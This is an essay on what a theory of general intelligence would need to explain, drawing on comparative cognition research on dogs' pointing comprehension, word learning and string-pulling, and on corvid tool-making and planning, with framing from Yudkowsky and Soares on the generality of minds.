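# The missing theory of general intelligence: dogs, crows, octopuses, humans and machines

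## What a theory of general intelligence would have to explain

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems in many domains, including ones that neither evolution nor training specifically prepared an animal or machine for. Humans have far more of it than any other animal, and no agreed theory explains why. Most of the relevant evidence comes from comparative cognition, the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and solve problems. People who forecast when machines will match the breadth of human intelligence have recently become interested in the missing theory too.

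Bees build hives and beavers build dams, both largely by instinct, and neither animal can do the other's work. Humans inherit neither skill, but they learn to build both, along with skyscrapers and Moon rockets, which none of their ancestors needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles deep. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal vehicles, although they did not evolve to do either.

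Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging how general a mind is by how much it learns, rather than how much it already knows. They imagine two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well drive her usual routes faster, but Beth can get anywhere, and she could plan around rush-hour traffic or even help lay out another town. Much of human learning seems to be like Beth's. Mice can learn too, for instance to get through a maze, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what people have that mice lack.

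### Breadth, the g factor and human-level performance

Besides breadth of learning, "general intelligence" can mean two other things. Psychologists who study mental tests often mean the g factor, a statistical factor that summarises the tendency of individuals who do well on one test to do well on others. Some writers on AI mean human-level performance, which is doing tasks about as well as a competent person.

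These three don't always occur together. Researchers have reported a g factor in mice, dogs and some birds as well as in primates, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018), but no mouse has anything like human breadth. Breadth could also exist without a g factor. If everyone in a population were identical and could learn surgery, sailing and algebra equally well, they would all get the same score on any given test, so there would be no individual differences for a factor to summarise.

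Performance is also distinct from breadth. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. A four-year-old child can learn words, games and how to use new gadgets, but does most of these things worse than an adult. Breadth also comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. AlphaGo mastered Go, and variants of its algorithm later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games, but they still could not drive to the shop and buy milk.

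In writing about animals, these quantities can also be confused with G, a score that compares the results of whole species. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) attributes much of the resulting argument to unclear definitions, some of which refer to results on tasks and others to the processes behind those results. The paper's own notion of generality concerns the range of tasks an individual can cope with, which is close to breadth of learning.

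### What a theory adds to a definition

Yudkowsky and Soares say that no "mature formal theory" of generality exists yet. They call one mind more general than another if it predicts and steers events across a wider range of environments, but they have no way of counting environments and challenges that would make this precise. Formal definitions exist for machines, including one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, but a formula for scoring a mind doesn't explain how the mind achieves its score.

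Researchers can study intelligence without first defining it. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that people can observe without understanding it, as they once observed fire. Decades earlier, the psychologist Euan Macphail defended a similar approach to animals. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), he thought a formal definition should come at the end of the inquiry, because an early one can lead researchers to overlook relevant evidence. For example, a researcher who defines intelligence as problem-solving will skip the literature on habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, even though habituation may turn out to share mechanisms with problem-solving. Macphail instead chose his evidence with two features of human intelligence in mind. People solve problems that no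 earlier generation met, and they rely heavily on experience to do it.

Fire also illustrates what the theory should contain. The word "fire" refers to something hot and flickering, while chemistry explains how burning works. It predicts which materials will burn, how much heat they will give off, and what will happen if someone wets the wood or shuts out the air. Similarly, a theory of general intelligence would have to describe the process that lets a mind learn in domains it was never prepared for. It would have to predict, before anyone runs the test, which minds have this ability and how much of it they have. It would also have to predict the effect of a small change, such as a slightly larger memory in an ape or a childhood without language in a human.

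The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on uniquely human cognition contains a small theory of this sort. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal must remember at least four items. An animal that can remember fewer than four will therefore miss the pattern, and one that can remember three would gain a new ability if it could remember one more. This gives a mechanism, a prediction and the effect of a small change, but only for one pattern. No accepted theory does the same for the whole range of human learning.

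Some people doubt that a theory of general intelligence is possible, either because the mind seems too special or because its workings may be too messy. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* with arguments of varying strength. They recall that scientists have often declared a phenomenon beyond explanation and been wrong, as the vitalists were about life. This gives some reason for optimism but doesn't show what the theory would look like. They also observe that a mother predicts her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of brains do, so behaviour must contain structure that nobody has yet written down. Finally, they point out that mathematicians already have exact ways to weigh a hypothesis's simplicity against its fit to the evidence, a problem that once sounded purely philosophical.

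Their argument from regularity is most relevant to breadth. Roughly the same genes produced brains that could chip handaxes and brains that could design nuclear reactors. If each skill needed its own specialised brain area, people would have had to evolve one for reactors before they could build them. They did not, so the same machinery must support many different skills.

This seems right, and it is good evidence for shared machinery, but it is weaker evidence that the machinery is one thing or that a short theory could describe it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that every human cognitive trait exists in some other species and that only the combination is unique to humans. Much of the progress from handaxes to reactors may also have depended on knowledge that people handed down, in which case a theory of the individual brain would explain only part of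 it.

### Why tests across species are hard to read

A theory that predicts how much ability different minds have must be tested against measurements, and fair measurements are difficult to get. If a monkey solves a problem and a pigeon fails, the pigeon may be less intelligent, or it may see the display poorly, struggle to work the apparatus with its beak, or not care about the reward. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) therefore requires that every animal in a comparison be able to perceive and handle the materials and want to take part. Closely related species are easier to match on senses and movement, though perhaps not on motivation.

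Psychologists call these influences contextual variables. Experimenters cannot simply equalise them because, as Macphail remarks, it makes no sense to compare the hunger of two species. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed an alternative he called systematic variation. The experimenter tests the failing species at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, while the other species succeeds across a wide range, hunger is probably not the explanation. The experimenter then has to repeat the procedure for the size of the reward, the demands on eyesight and so on. This takes a lot of time, and few researchers had done it when Macphail wrote.

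Rearing also matters, especially in comparisons with humans. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) reviewed nine studies that reported better social understanding in children than in apes. In all nine, the apes were tested in cages and the children were not. Nearly all the apes had grown up in institutions, with little daily experience of human pointing. In one of the studies, young children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. Leavens later compared the children with the only two apes in the sample that had grown up in human surroundings, and those two did about as well as the children. Two animals are weak evidence, but a second case involves far more. Researchers had reported that roughly half of a group of one-year-olds pointed at toys from where they were, whereas apes always moved as close as they could to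 food before gesturing. The toys were less than 2 metres from the children, but the food was 6 metres from the apes. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the children's distance, half of them signalled from where they were.

Comparisons can also mislead when they rest on wrong assumptions about humans. Psychologists long assumed that everyone has exact concepts of number, but cross-cultural studies showed that these concepts depend on having number words (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

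An animal may also succeed at a task without understanding it. Associative learning means learning which events or actions go together with which outcomes, without representing why, and it can produce behaviour that looks like insight. A cat at a puzzle box with food inside tries many movements until one happens to open it. Over repeated trials, the cat makes the useful movement more often and gradually stops making the others, until it opens the box at once. Someone who saw only the last trial might conclude that the cat understands the latch.

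Many researchers attribute an animal's behaviour to association rather than reasoning unless the evidence rules association out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* collects reasons to doubt that association should be the default. An explanation that needs a new associative rule for each experiment, devised after the result is known, is no simpler than one that explains all the results by a single ability. Modern associative models can also account for behaviour that researchers once considered a clear example of cognition, so the boundary between association and cognition is uncertain. In practice, the most informative tests are transfer tests, which give the animal new materials that it has not been rewarded for responding to.

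### Macphail's null hypothesis

By the 1980s comparative psychologists had spent decades looking for differences in intellect between animals and, in Macphail's view, had failed to establish any. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) he considered three explanations. Researchers might be misreading the data, for instance by making too much of contextual variables. Learning mechanisms might be so closely fitted to each species' way of life that comparing them is pointless. Or the differences might not exist. He preferred to assume the last, that no species of fish, reptile, bird or nonhuman mammal has a better intellect than any other. He suggested that human superiority may come entirely from an inborn device for acquiring language.

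One case makes the claim seem less absurd. Rats that ran down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed abruptly when the reward fell to 16, and ended up slower than rats that had never received more than 16. Goldfish that swam for 40 worms did not slow when the reward fell to 4. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, while fish only attach responses to stimuli. But he later trained goldfish on coloured targets with lines across them and found that the fish had linked the colours with the lines, which is the kind of link between stimuli he had said fish could not form. Rats, meanwhile, do not always react to a cut in reward. In a runway, they show no such effect when a weak sugar solution replaces a strong one.

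*Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) recounts a similar history for pigeons and the concept of sameness. In the test, an animal sees a sample and then has to choose whichever of two further stimuli matches it. An animal that has grasped the idea of matching should do well with stimuli it has never seen. Monkeys managed this after training with two stimuli and a single response to the sample. Pigeons mostly failed, apparently because they memorised each whole display. One experiment varied how often the birds had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Those that pecked once or not at all failed with new stimuli, while those that pecked 20 times did as well with new stimuli as with old ones. Colombo and two co-workers found in 2003 that 20 pecks were not enough when the birds had trained with only two stimuli. Two stimuli make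 four possible displays and three make twelve, which is perhaps too many to be worth memorising. With 20 pecks and three stimuli, the pigeons' results were indistinguishable from those of monkeys.

Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute because only failures count against it, and any failure could be due to the way the animal was tested. A chimpanzee's success is not evidence of a difference from pigeons until someone has tested pigeons for the same capacity with a method that suits them. After suitable training, pigeons have moved a box under a toy banana and climbed on it to reach the banana, in a copy of a famous chimpanzee experiment. Macphail admitted that there is "no finite catalogue" of contextual variables to eliminate. Thomas Zentall, who is sympathetic to him, concedes in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021) that it may never be possible to show the hypothesis false. That ought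 to count against it as a theory, even if it has been a very productive challenge. In the goldfish and pigeon cases, though, experimenters found the missing ability, so the hypothesis's defenders had more than an unknown variable to appeal to.

Most commentators at the time were hostile to Macphail's hypothesis. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that two of them called it an epitaph for the field. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do differ and that association does not explain everything they do. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (2020) cites a more specific counter-example. Primates, unlike pigeons, learn to sort pictures faster when they can use a rule about a single feature and ignore the others.

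Colombo and Scarf take a middle position, which is probably the most useful one. They accept that all the vertebrates they reviewed share the same mechanisms. But a pigeon needs 20 pecks and three stimuli where a monkey needs one response and two stimuli, and they take this need for special arrangements to be the real difference in intelligence. A mind that can transfer what it has learned with little help from the experimenter has more of what it needs to learn broadly.

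### Degree, kind and ancestry

Macphail defined the terms of that compromise. Two species differ in kind if one has a mechanism that the other lacks, and in degree if both have it but one uses it more efficiently. Darwin held that the difference between human and animal minds is "one of degree and not of kind", a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* treats as a root of the field. Macphail disagreed about humans. Shettleworth (2012), in *Modularity, comparative cognition and human uniqueness*, finds that recent research gives Darwin's view both unprecedented support and new reasons for doubt.

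Differences of degree and differences of kind are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. An animal with three memory slots and one with four differ only in degree, yet only the second can recognise ABAB. A sharp break in what animals can do is therefore compatible with gradual differences in the underlying mechanisms, and a theory has to specify whether the difference between humans and other animals lies in the abilities or in the mechanisms.

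A theory of general intelligence also has to explain where a shared ability came from. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, so a skill found in both may simply be inherited. Scrub jays and cuttlefish both seem to keep track of what they ate, where and when, but their lineages split more than 550 million years ago. If the ability is real in both, it may well have come from convergent evolution, the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to wings, which evolved separately in birds, bats and insects.

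Convergence helps to show which conditions of life favour an ability. It could also show that very different brains can support the same ability, but this inference needs some care, because two minds might do the same job with different parts. Wings do this. A bat's wing consists of extended fingers, while an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) questions the common assumption that distant lineages arrived at the same general intelligence.

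Living species sit at the tips of a branching tree, not on a ladder with humans at the top, so a goldfish is not a primitive version of a rat. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) goes further and argues that mental skills need not come together. Some species are exceptional in one domain and poor in others, which suggests that following a pointing finger, using a tool and cooperating with a partner can evolve independently.

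## Dogs: skilled with people, limited with physical problems

Dogs can be good at one kind of problem and poor at another. Many dogs can find hidden food by following a person's pointing finger, a task at which chimpanzees usually fail. But if two strings cross and only one has food on the end, dogs tend to pull the wrong string, and 20 trials of practice do not help.

Dogs have a far better sense of smell than humans, and they follow simple gestures much as a small child does. Humans are clearly better at working out how objects are connected, which infants begin to do at around eight months. Humans are also clearly better at using words. A few exceptional dogs know as many names as a toddler, but they do much less with them.

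### Following a pointing finger

In the usual test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers, points to the right one and lets the animal choose. Dogs can also use a turn of the head, a gaze or a nod, according to Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*

In 2002 Brian Hare and three colleagues gave a version of this test to 11 dogs and 11 chimpanzees. The experimenter reached towards the right container, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine of the dogs used these cues to find the food, but only two of the chimpanzees did. The team then compared seven dogs with seven wolves that humans had raised. Every dog beat chance with at least one type of cue, but no individual wolf did. As a group, the wolves did slightly better than chance when the experimenter both looked and pointed. Dogs and wolves did equally well in a memory game without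 gestures, so the dogs were not better at every game run by a human.

The comparison with chimpanzees has two weaknesses. Pet dogs live among people who point at things, and most captive apes do not. Leavens and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons of apes with children. The second weakness, which is easier to remove, is that a chimpanzee may think the person is pointing at the container rather than at the food inside. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, avoided this problem by leaving the objects in plain view. The experimenter pointed to an object that she wanted but could not reach, and the animal had to fetch it. The 32 dogs understood the pointing, but the 20 chimpanzees did not.

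The evidence from dogs themselves has turned out to be weaker than it looked. *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the same pointing test run at 20 sites. The researchers tested 704 dogs and analysed data from 455, excluding the others mostly because they did not finish all the trials. Before pointing, the experimenter either made eye contact and spoke to the dog in a high-pitched voice, or looked away and cleared her throat. Human infants follow a point only if signals like eye contact show that it is meant for them. If dogs also treat pointing as communication, they should have followed the friendly point and ignored the other.

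Most dogs favoured one side. Overall, the dogs chose correctly 53% of the time in the first condition and 52% in the second. Guessing would give 50%. Both results were statistically better than chance, but only because the sample was so large. Each dog had eight trials per condition, so 53% means about 4.2 correct choices instead of 4. The reported statistics imply an effect size of roughly 0.16 standard deviations above chance.

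This result doesn't show that dogs cannot follow pointing. ManyDogs Project and colleagues suspect that their gesture was too hard to notice. The experimenter pointed across her body for two seconds, with her finger about 30 centimetres from the cup, and never looked at the cup. In Hare's experiment with wolves, the finger was 10 to 15 centimetres from the bowl. The missing glance probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Hare's dogs also followed a point when the experimenter looked only at them. Some of the difference remains unexplained, because 61 dogs in Vienna saw the same gesture in the ManyDogs pilot study and got 60% right in the friendly condition. The main study also provides little evidence about whether dogs understand pointing as communication, because its dogs barely followed either kind of point.

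*Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Dogs followed a pointing gesture on about 76% of trials in Germany, 70% in Mongolia and 67% in Madagascar. The result was not reliably above chance in Vanuatu, at 59%, or in Peru, where only eight dogs gave usable data. The study also reversed the roles: the dog knew where the food was, and the owner had to find it by watching the dog. Owners in Vanuatu were the best at this, although their dogs had the lowest scores at following a point.

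A dog that reliably follows a pointing finger may be treating the gesture as an order to go somewhere rather than as information. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* (2020) reviews evidence for this, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, dogs ignored the gesture when they had better information of their own, and they followed a child's pointing as readily as an adult's, which is odd if they were responding to authority. Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, still call the question controversial.

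### Domestication or experience with people

Hare and his colleagues considered three origins for the skill. Dogs might have inherited it from wolves, which hunt in packs and have to watch each other. They might learn it by living with people, or it might have evolved during domestication. The wolves' poor results counted against inheritance. To check whether experience mattered, the team tested 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks. Some lived with families, and others lived in a kennel with their littermates and saw people for only a few minutes a day. The kennel puppies did as well as the family puppies, and older puppies did no better than younger ones. The team concluded that the skill had evolved during domestication.

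Hare and Tomasello (2005) argue in *Human-like social skills in dogs?* that dogs first became able to read human gestures because domestication selected for less fear of humans and less aggression towards them. An animal that isn't afraid of people can watch what they do, so breeders need not have chosen dogs for this skill.

The best evidence for this side comes from puppies. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021), by Hannah Salomons and colleagues, compared dog and wolf puppies aged 5 to 18 weeks. The dogs were more attracted to humans, made more eye contact and read gestures better, but the two groups were similar on tests of memory and self-control that did not involve people. Hansen Wheat and colleagues objected that the dogs' move to a human home might explain the result. Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Hansen Wheat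 et al*, analysed the data further and stood by their conclusion. They also pointed out that the wolves had grown up with more human contact than the dogs, so if experience explained the result, the wolves should have done better.

*Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (2009) found that four-month-old dogs followed a brief point from a distance and wolves of the same age did not. Adults of both species followed it, with no difference between them. The groups had only seven or eight animals each, and the difference at four months barely reached statistical significance, so neither result is very secure. Still, wolves can evidently acquire the skill. Trained seals can also use human cues, although they were not bred to do so.

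In *From “man’s best friend” to “bad dogs”* (2018), Huber wrote that studies of dogs and wolves raised in the same way had begun to challenge the domestication account. He puts more weight on ecology. The ancestors of dogs went from hunting in groups to scavenging human refuse, and mothers came to raise pups mostly by themselves instead of with the pack's help. Both changes made the animals depend less on each other and more on people.

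The evidence seems to best fit a combination of domestication and learning. Domestication probably made dogs attend to people earlier and with less exposure, but at least some wolves can learn to attend to them later. In Macphail's terms, this would be a difference of degree, since it doesn't require any mechanism that wolves lack.

### Dogs that learn names

In 2004, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that Rico, a border collie, knew the names of about 200 objects. When they put a new toy among familiar ones and asked for it by a name he had never heard, he usually brought the new toy, apparently by elimination. By 2011, another border collie, Chaser, had learned the names of roughly 1,000 objects after about three years of intensive training.

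Later, *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2026) studied how a small group of such dogs, called Gifted Word Learners, learn new names. One of them, a border collie called Miso, knows the names of about 200 toys, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Dogs Are ‘Gifted Word Learners’ That Learn Language by Eavesdropping*. The dogs learned new names just as well when they overheard their owners talking to another person as when their owners spoke to them directly. Children can learn words by overhearing at 18 months. *“Gifted word learner” dogs can pick up new words* (Ham, 2026) explains that the dogs could also link a name to a toy when they did not hear the name and see the toy at the same time. This is harder to explain as a simple association between a sound and whatever is in view.

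Chaser learned about one name a day. That is not obviously slower than a toddler, since a child of three may say about a thousand words. But the child learns most of them without being drilled, and they include words for actions, properties, people and places as well as things. Children also use words to ask, refuse, complain and talk about what is absent, and they join them into sentences that nobody has taught them. The dogs mainly learned labels. Chaser could do more than fetch, responding to a few commands combined with the names of toys, but she was still carrying out requests.

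Dror expects the similarity with toddlers to have limits. She told scilog, the magazine of the Austrian Science Fund, that the underlying mechanisms are probably different, and that children and dogs are likely to differ in how far they can take another person's perspective. Vetmeduni, the veterinary university in Vienna, describes Gifted Word Learners as very rare and attributes their ability to a combination of individual predisposition and life experience. Most dogs do not learn names this way, so the similarity with toddlers does not extend to dogs in general.

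### Pulling strings

The most informative experiments on physical problems use string. Osthaus, Lea and Slater (2005), in *Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) fail to show understanding of means-end connections*, put a treat in a box with clear plastic walls. The treat was attached to a string that ran out through a gap at the bottom, with a wooden block on the outer end. A dog could get the treat by pawing at the string or by taking the block in its mouth. In principle, it could see how the problem worked before touching anything.

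In the first experiment, all 16 dogs learned to get the food by pulling a single string. When the string lay straight ahead of them, they soon needed only a second or two. The experimenters then laid it diagonally, so that the end outside the box was no longer in line with the treat. Pulling it took the same movements as before, but the dogs slowed down again, and 13 of the 16 pawed at least once at the part of the barrier nearest the food, where there was no string. They improved with practice, but a dog that had understood the connection between the string and the food would have gone to the end of the string at once, wherever it was.

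A test with one string cannot show much more, because a dog that paws at any string sticking out will eventually get the treat. The remaining experiments therefore used two strings, only one of which was attached to food. The experimenters varied the layout so that pulling the string whose end was nearest the food worked in some layouts but not in others.

| Layout of the two strings | If the dog pulls the string nearest the food | If the dog understands the connection | What the dogs did |
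|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel and straight ahead | Right | Right | Mostly right: 22 of 24 dogs chose correctly on more than half the trials when the strings were close together, and 16 of 24 when they were 50 cm apart |
| Parallel but slanted, food on the outer string | Right | Right | 11 of 12 dogs chose correctly on more than half the trials |
| Parallel but slanted, food in line with the end of the empty string | Wrong | Right | At chance: five dogs chose correctly on more than half the trials and five on fewer than half |
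| Crossed | Wrong | Right | Below chance: eight of 12 dogs chose correctly on fewer than half the trials, and none on more than half |

The most telling result came from the crossed strings. Pulling the nearest string first never got the dogs the treat, but they continued to prefer it. They pulled the correct string first on only about 7 or 8 trials out of 20 and showed no sign of improvement.

The rule of pulling the nearest string doesn't predict the results perfectly. A dog that always followed it would have been wrong on every crossed trial, but the dogs were right on about 37% of them. They were inconsistent even with straight strings, where the rule works, and never got beyond about 70% correct. If they also broke the rule 30% of the time with crossed strings, they should have been right on about 30% of those trials, which is fairly close to the actual result. The slanted strings fit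 less well, since the same reasoning predicts a result clearly below chance there too. Even so, the dogs could have produced all these results without understanding the connection.

Osthaus and colleagues admit that the dogs may have known which string to pull but been unable to resist the one near the food, although the dogs showed no sign of conflict. Dogs are also poorly equipped to handle objects, and they live with people who do it for them. In another experiment, two grey parrots that had been trained to use words asked their trainers for a treat hanging on a string instead of pulling it up. Parrots without this training solved the problem easily. A dog may likewise have less reason to work on a problem when a human is sitting behind it.

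Dogs can also improve with practice more than the 2005 results suggest. Riemer, Müller and colleagues (2013) returned to the question in *Dogs can learn to attend to connectivity in string pulling tasks*, partly because dogs had succeeded at a related task in which the food rests on something they can pull. As the title states, dogs can learn to attend to the connection, though they don't seem inclined to look for it without training. Whitt, Douglas and colleagues (2009), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding*, found a similar limit in cats, whereas Albiach-Serrano, Bugnyar and Call note that primates, parrots and members of the crow family solve simple string problems spontaneously.

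### Whether dogs are exceptional

By 2018 two of the string-pulling researchers, Lea and Osthaus, suspected that enthusiasm for dogs had become excessive. In their review *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018), they asked whether dogs are more capable than one would expect of a domestic member of the order Carnivora whose ancestors hunted in groups. They compared dogs with other carnivorans such as cats and spotted hyenas, other social hunters such as dolphins and chimpanzees, and other domestic animals such as horses and pigeons. The review covered the senses, physical problems, navigation, social skills and self-awareness.

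Lea and Osthaus concluded that dog cognition "does not look exceptional". According to a University of Exeter (2018) account of the review, they found a comparable species that did at least as well in each case. Dogs do not seem to learn associations any better than other animals do. They can find their way around small spaces, but so can other species. Lea and Osthaus explicitly reject Macphail's hypothesis. They also warn that research on many of the comparison species is thin, so some of their conclusions could change.

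Huber, who helped edit the journal issue in which the review appeared, thought many dog researchers would find its conclusion surprising, if not provocative. His counter-example is over-imitation, or copying demonstrated steps that do nothing to achieve the goal. Researchers had seen it in humans but not in other primates, and two papers then reported the first evidence of it in dogs. If that evidence holds up, dogs share with humans a social habit that apes appear to lack. Over-imitation can help a learner pick up a technique whose purpose it doesn't yet understand.

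The review's definition of exceptional is also a problem because it considers one ability at a time. Dogs could have an unusual combination of abilities even if some other animal matches each one, just as a decathlete can be exceptional even though a specialist can beat him at each event. The review is good evidence against dogs being unusually intelligent across the board, but weaker evidence against their having an unusual combination of social skills. Canterbury Christ Church University's *The public interest in dog intelligence*, a reply to offended dog owners by one of the review's authors, says that dogs are special as companions and workers, though ponies can also guide blind people and rats can sniff out tuberculosis.

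### What dogs leave a theory to explain

The change that made dogs better with people apparently did not make them better at string problems, as it should have if one general ability determined how well an animal did at everything. Less fear of humans and more interest in them could improve a dog's results on social tests without changing its capacity to learn. A theory of general intelligence needs to include a way to distinguish this kind of improvement from an increase in the range of problems an animal can solve.

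Gifted dogs learn many more names than other dogs, yet several come from the same breed as many ordinary pets. The large gap in neuron counts between dogs and humans therefore does not help to explain why one border collie learns hundreds of names and another does not. The theory would also have to explain which predispositions and experiences matter, and whether they help a dog with anything other than names.

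In the string experiments, dogs learned quickly in most of the layouts, but they seem to have learned where to paw. When the layout changed, much of what they had learned was no longer useful. At around eight months, human infants begin to use one object deliberately to get another, whether it is a string, a cloth or a support. A theory of general intelligence should explain what the infants have acquired and why dogs do not acquire it from 20 trials with crossed strings. Researchers could study this by taking dogs that have learned to attend to the connection and giving them an unfamiliar problem with a cloth or a chain. Dogs that solved it would have learned something more general than how to pull string.

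## Crows: results like those of apes from a differently built brain

Unlike dogs, corvids (the crow family, which includes ravens, rooks and jays) solve simple string problems without training. Bastos and Taylor note that researchers still disagree about whether birds pull strings by association alone. Researchers have similar disagreements about most of the impressive results with corvids.

The disagreements matter because corvids are a good test of whether complex cognition needs a brain like a primate's. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and birds have no layered neocortex, the sheet of tissue that makes up most of a primate's brain. If a crow reasons as an ape does, reasoning cannot depend on that tissue. But if crows and apes get similar scores through ordinary associative learning, which many simpler animals share, those scores are much weaker evidence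 about what kind of brain reasoning requires.

### Hooks, bent wire and joined sticks

New Caledonian crows, from the South Pacific, are the only animals besides humans known to make hooks in the wild. To make one, a crow picks a forked stem, removes the material above and below the fork, and shapes what is left into a hook, according to *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*. It then uses the tool to pull prey out of holes.

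Inheritance and learning both seem to contribute to the crows' tool use. All New Caledonian crows apparently use plain sticks, and some also cut stepped tools from pandanus leaves. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that captive adults who had never made pandanus tools did not start when given the leaves. Young crows watch their parents closely and need a year or more to make these tools as well as adults do.

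In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, after her mate had flown off with the proper tool. At the time, nobody knew that wild crows bent their tools, so Betty seemed to have had an insight, meaning that she had worked out the solution before acting. Children up to the age of five fail the task, and most succeed only at about eight, according to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*.

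Field researchers later found a simpler explanation. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten bent the shafts of some or all of their tools. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled it with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants. The same vigorous movement puts a sharp bend in soft wire. Betty had grown up in the wild before her capture, and she may have been bending the wire the way wild crows bend stems.

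Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that Betty understood something about the task. In later trials with aluminium strips, she bent straight ones and partly straightened U-shaped ones. Rutz and colleagues suggest that a control task in which the wire did not need bending would have made the original result much easier to interpret. They also think rooks now provide better evidence of spontaneous hook-making, because captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks and researchers have never seen wild rooks forage with tools.

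Betty's case also makes the comparison with children less impressive, because evolution had probably prepared her rather well for bending wire into hooks and has done little to prepare a five-year-old for it.

The best evidence of invention in New Caledonian crows comes from tools they have to assemble. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018), eight crows first learned to push food out of a box with a long stick. The experimenters then replaced the stick with hollow syringe barrels and thin rods, all too short to reach the food. Four of the crows pushed a rod into a barrel and used the longer tool to get the food, after handling the pieces for only about four to six minutes. One joined the pieces on its first attempt, and the others failed three, seven and ten times first.

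The crows also seemed to know when they needed a longer tool. They tried a joined tool first on 79% of trials when the food was far away, but on only 29% when a single piece could reach it. The difference was statistically significant for just two of the four birds. In a final test with even shorter pieces, one crow, Mango, built tools from three and four parts. The other two birds tested never tried to add a third part.

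The crows might have made their first joined tool by accident, since the species habitually pokes sticks into holes. Von Bayern and colleagues think this unlikely because the birds pushed the pieces together slowly and firmly, which is not how they probe for food, and carried the result straight to the box. These are reasonable points, but the habit could still have made the first join much easier to discover. Mango's longer tools are harder to explain as an accident, but by then joining pieces had brought him food many times, and he could have repeated the action when the tool was still too short without picturing the finished tool.

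Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan, the classic case of an animal joining pieces to make a tool, took more than an hour to do it. He succeeded soon after a person showed him the hole in one piece by poking a finger into it. Köhler called Sultan's success insight, but von Bayern and colleagues reply that the word only labels the sudden change in behaviour. They suspect that the crows may simulate actions mentally, but concede that nobody has written down a model of how that would work.

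### Planning for the next morning

Some corvids hide food and seem to plan for the next day's meals, but this could be a specialised skill for storing food. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore chose tasks that wild ravens do not perform. They taught the birds to open a box with a stone and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Later, in a different place and with the box and the person out of sight, they let a raven choose one object from a tray holding the useful item and three useless ones, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. The box or the person appeared only after a delay.

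Five hand-raised ravens took part, with three or four in each condition.

| Experiment | Delay | Small food reward also on the tray | Results with the stone | Results with the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | Chose and used it on about 11 of 14 trials | Chose 143 of 144 tokens and traded 78% of them |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | Chose and used it on 89% of trials | Chose and traded it on 96% of trials |
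| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | Chose it on 74% of trials | Chose it on 73% of trials |
| 4 | Almost none | Yes | Chose it on every trial | Chose it on every trial |

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise that the ravens picked the useful object on the first trial in all eight cases, before they could have learned that saving it would bring a reward. They also emphasise that the ravens resisted the small reward more often when the larger one was coming sooner. If the ravens had only become fond of the stone, the delay should have made no difference. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan as well as apes do, and that the ravens traded better than orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees.

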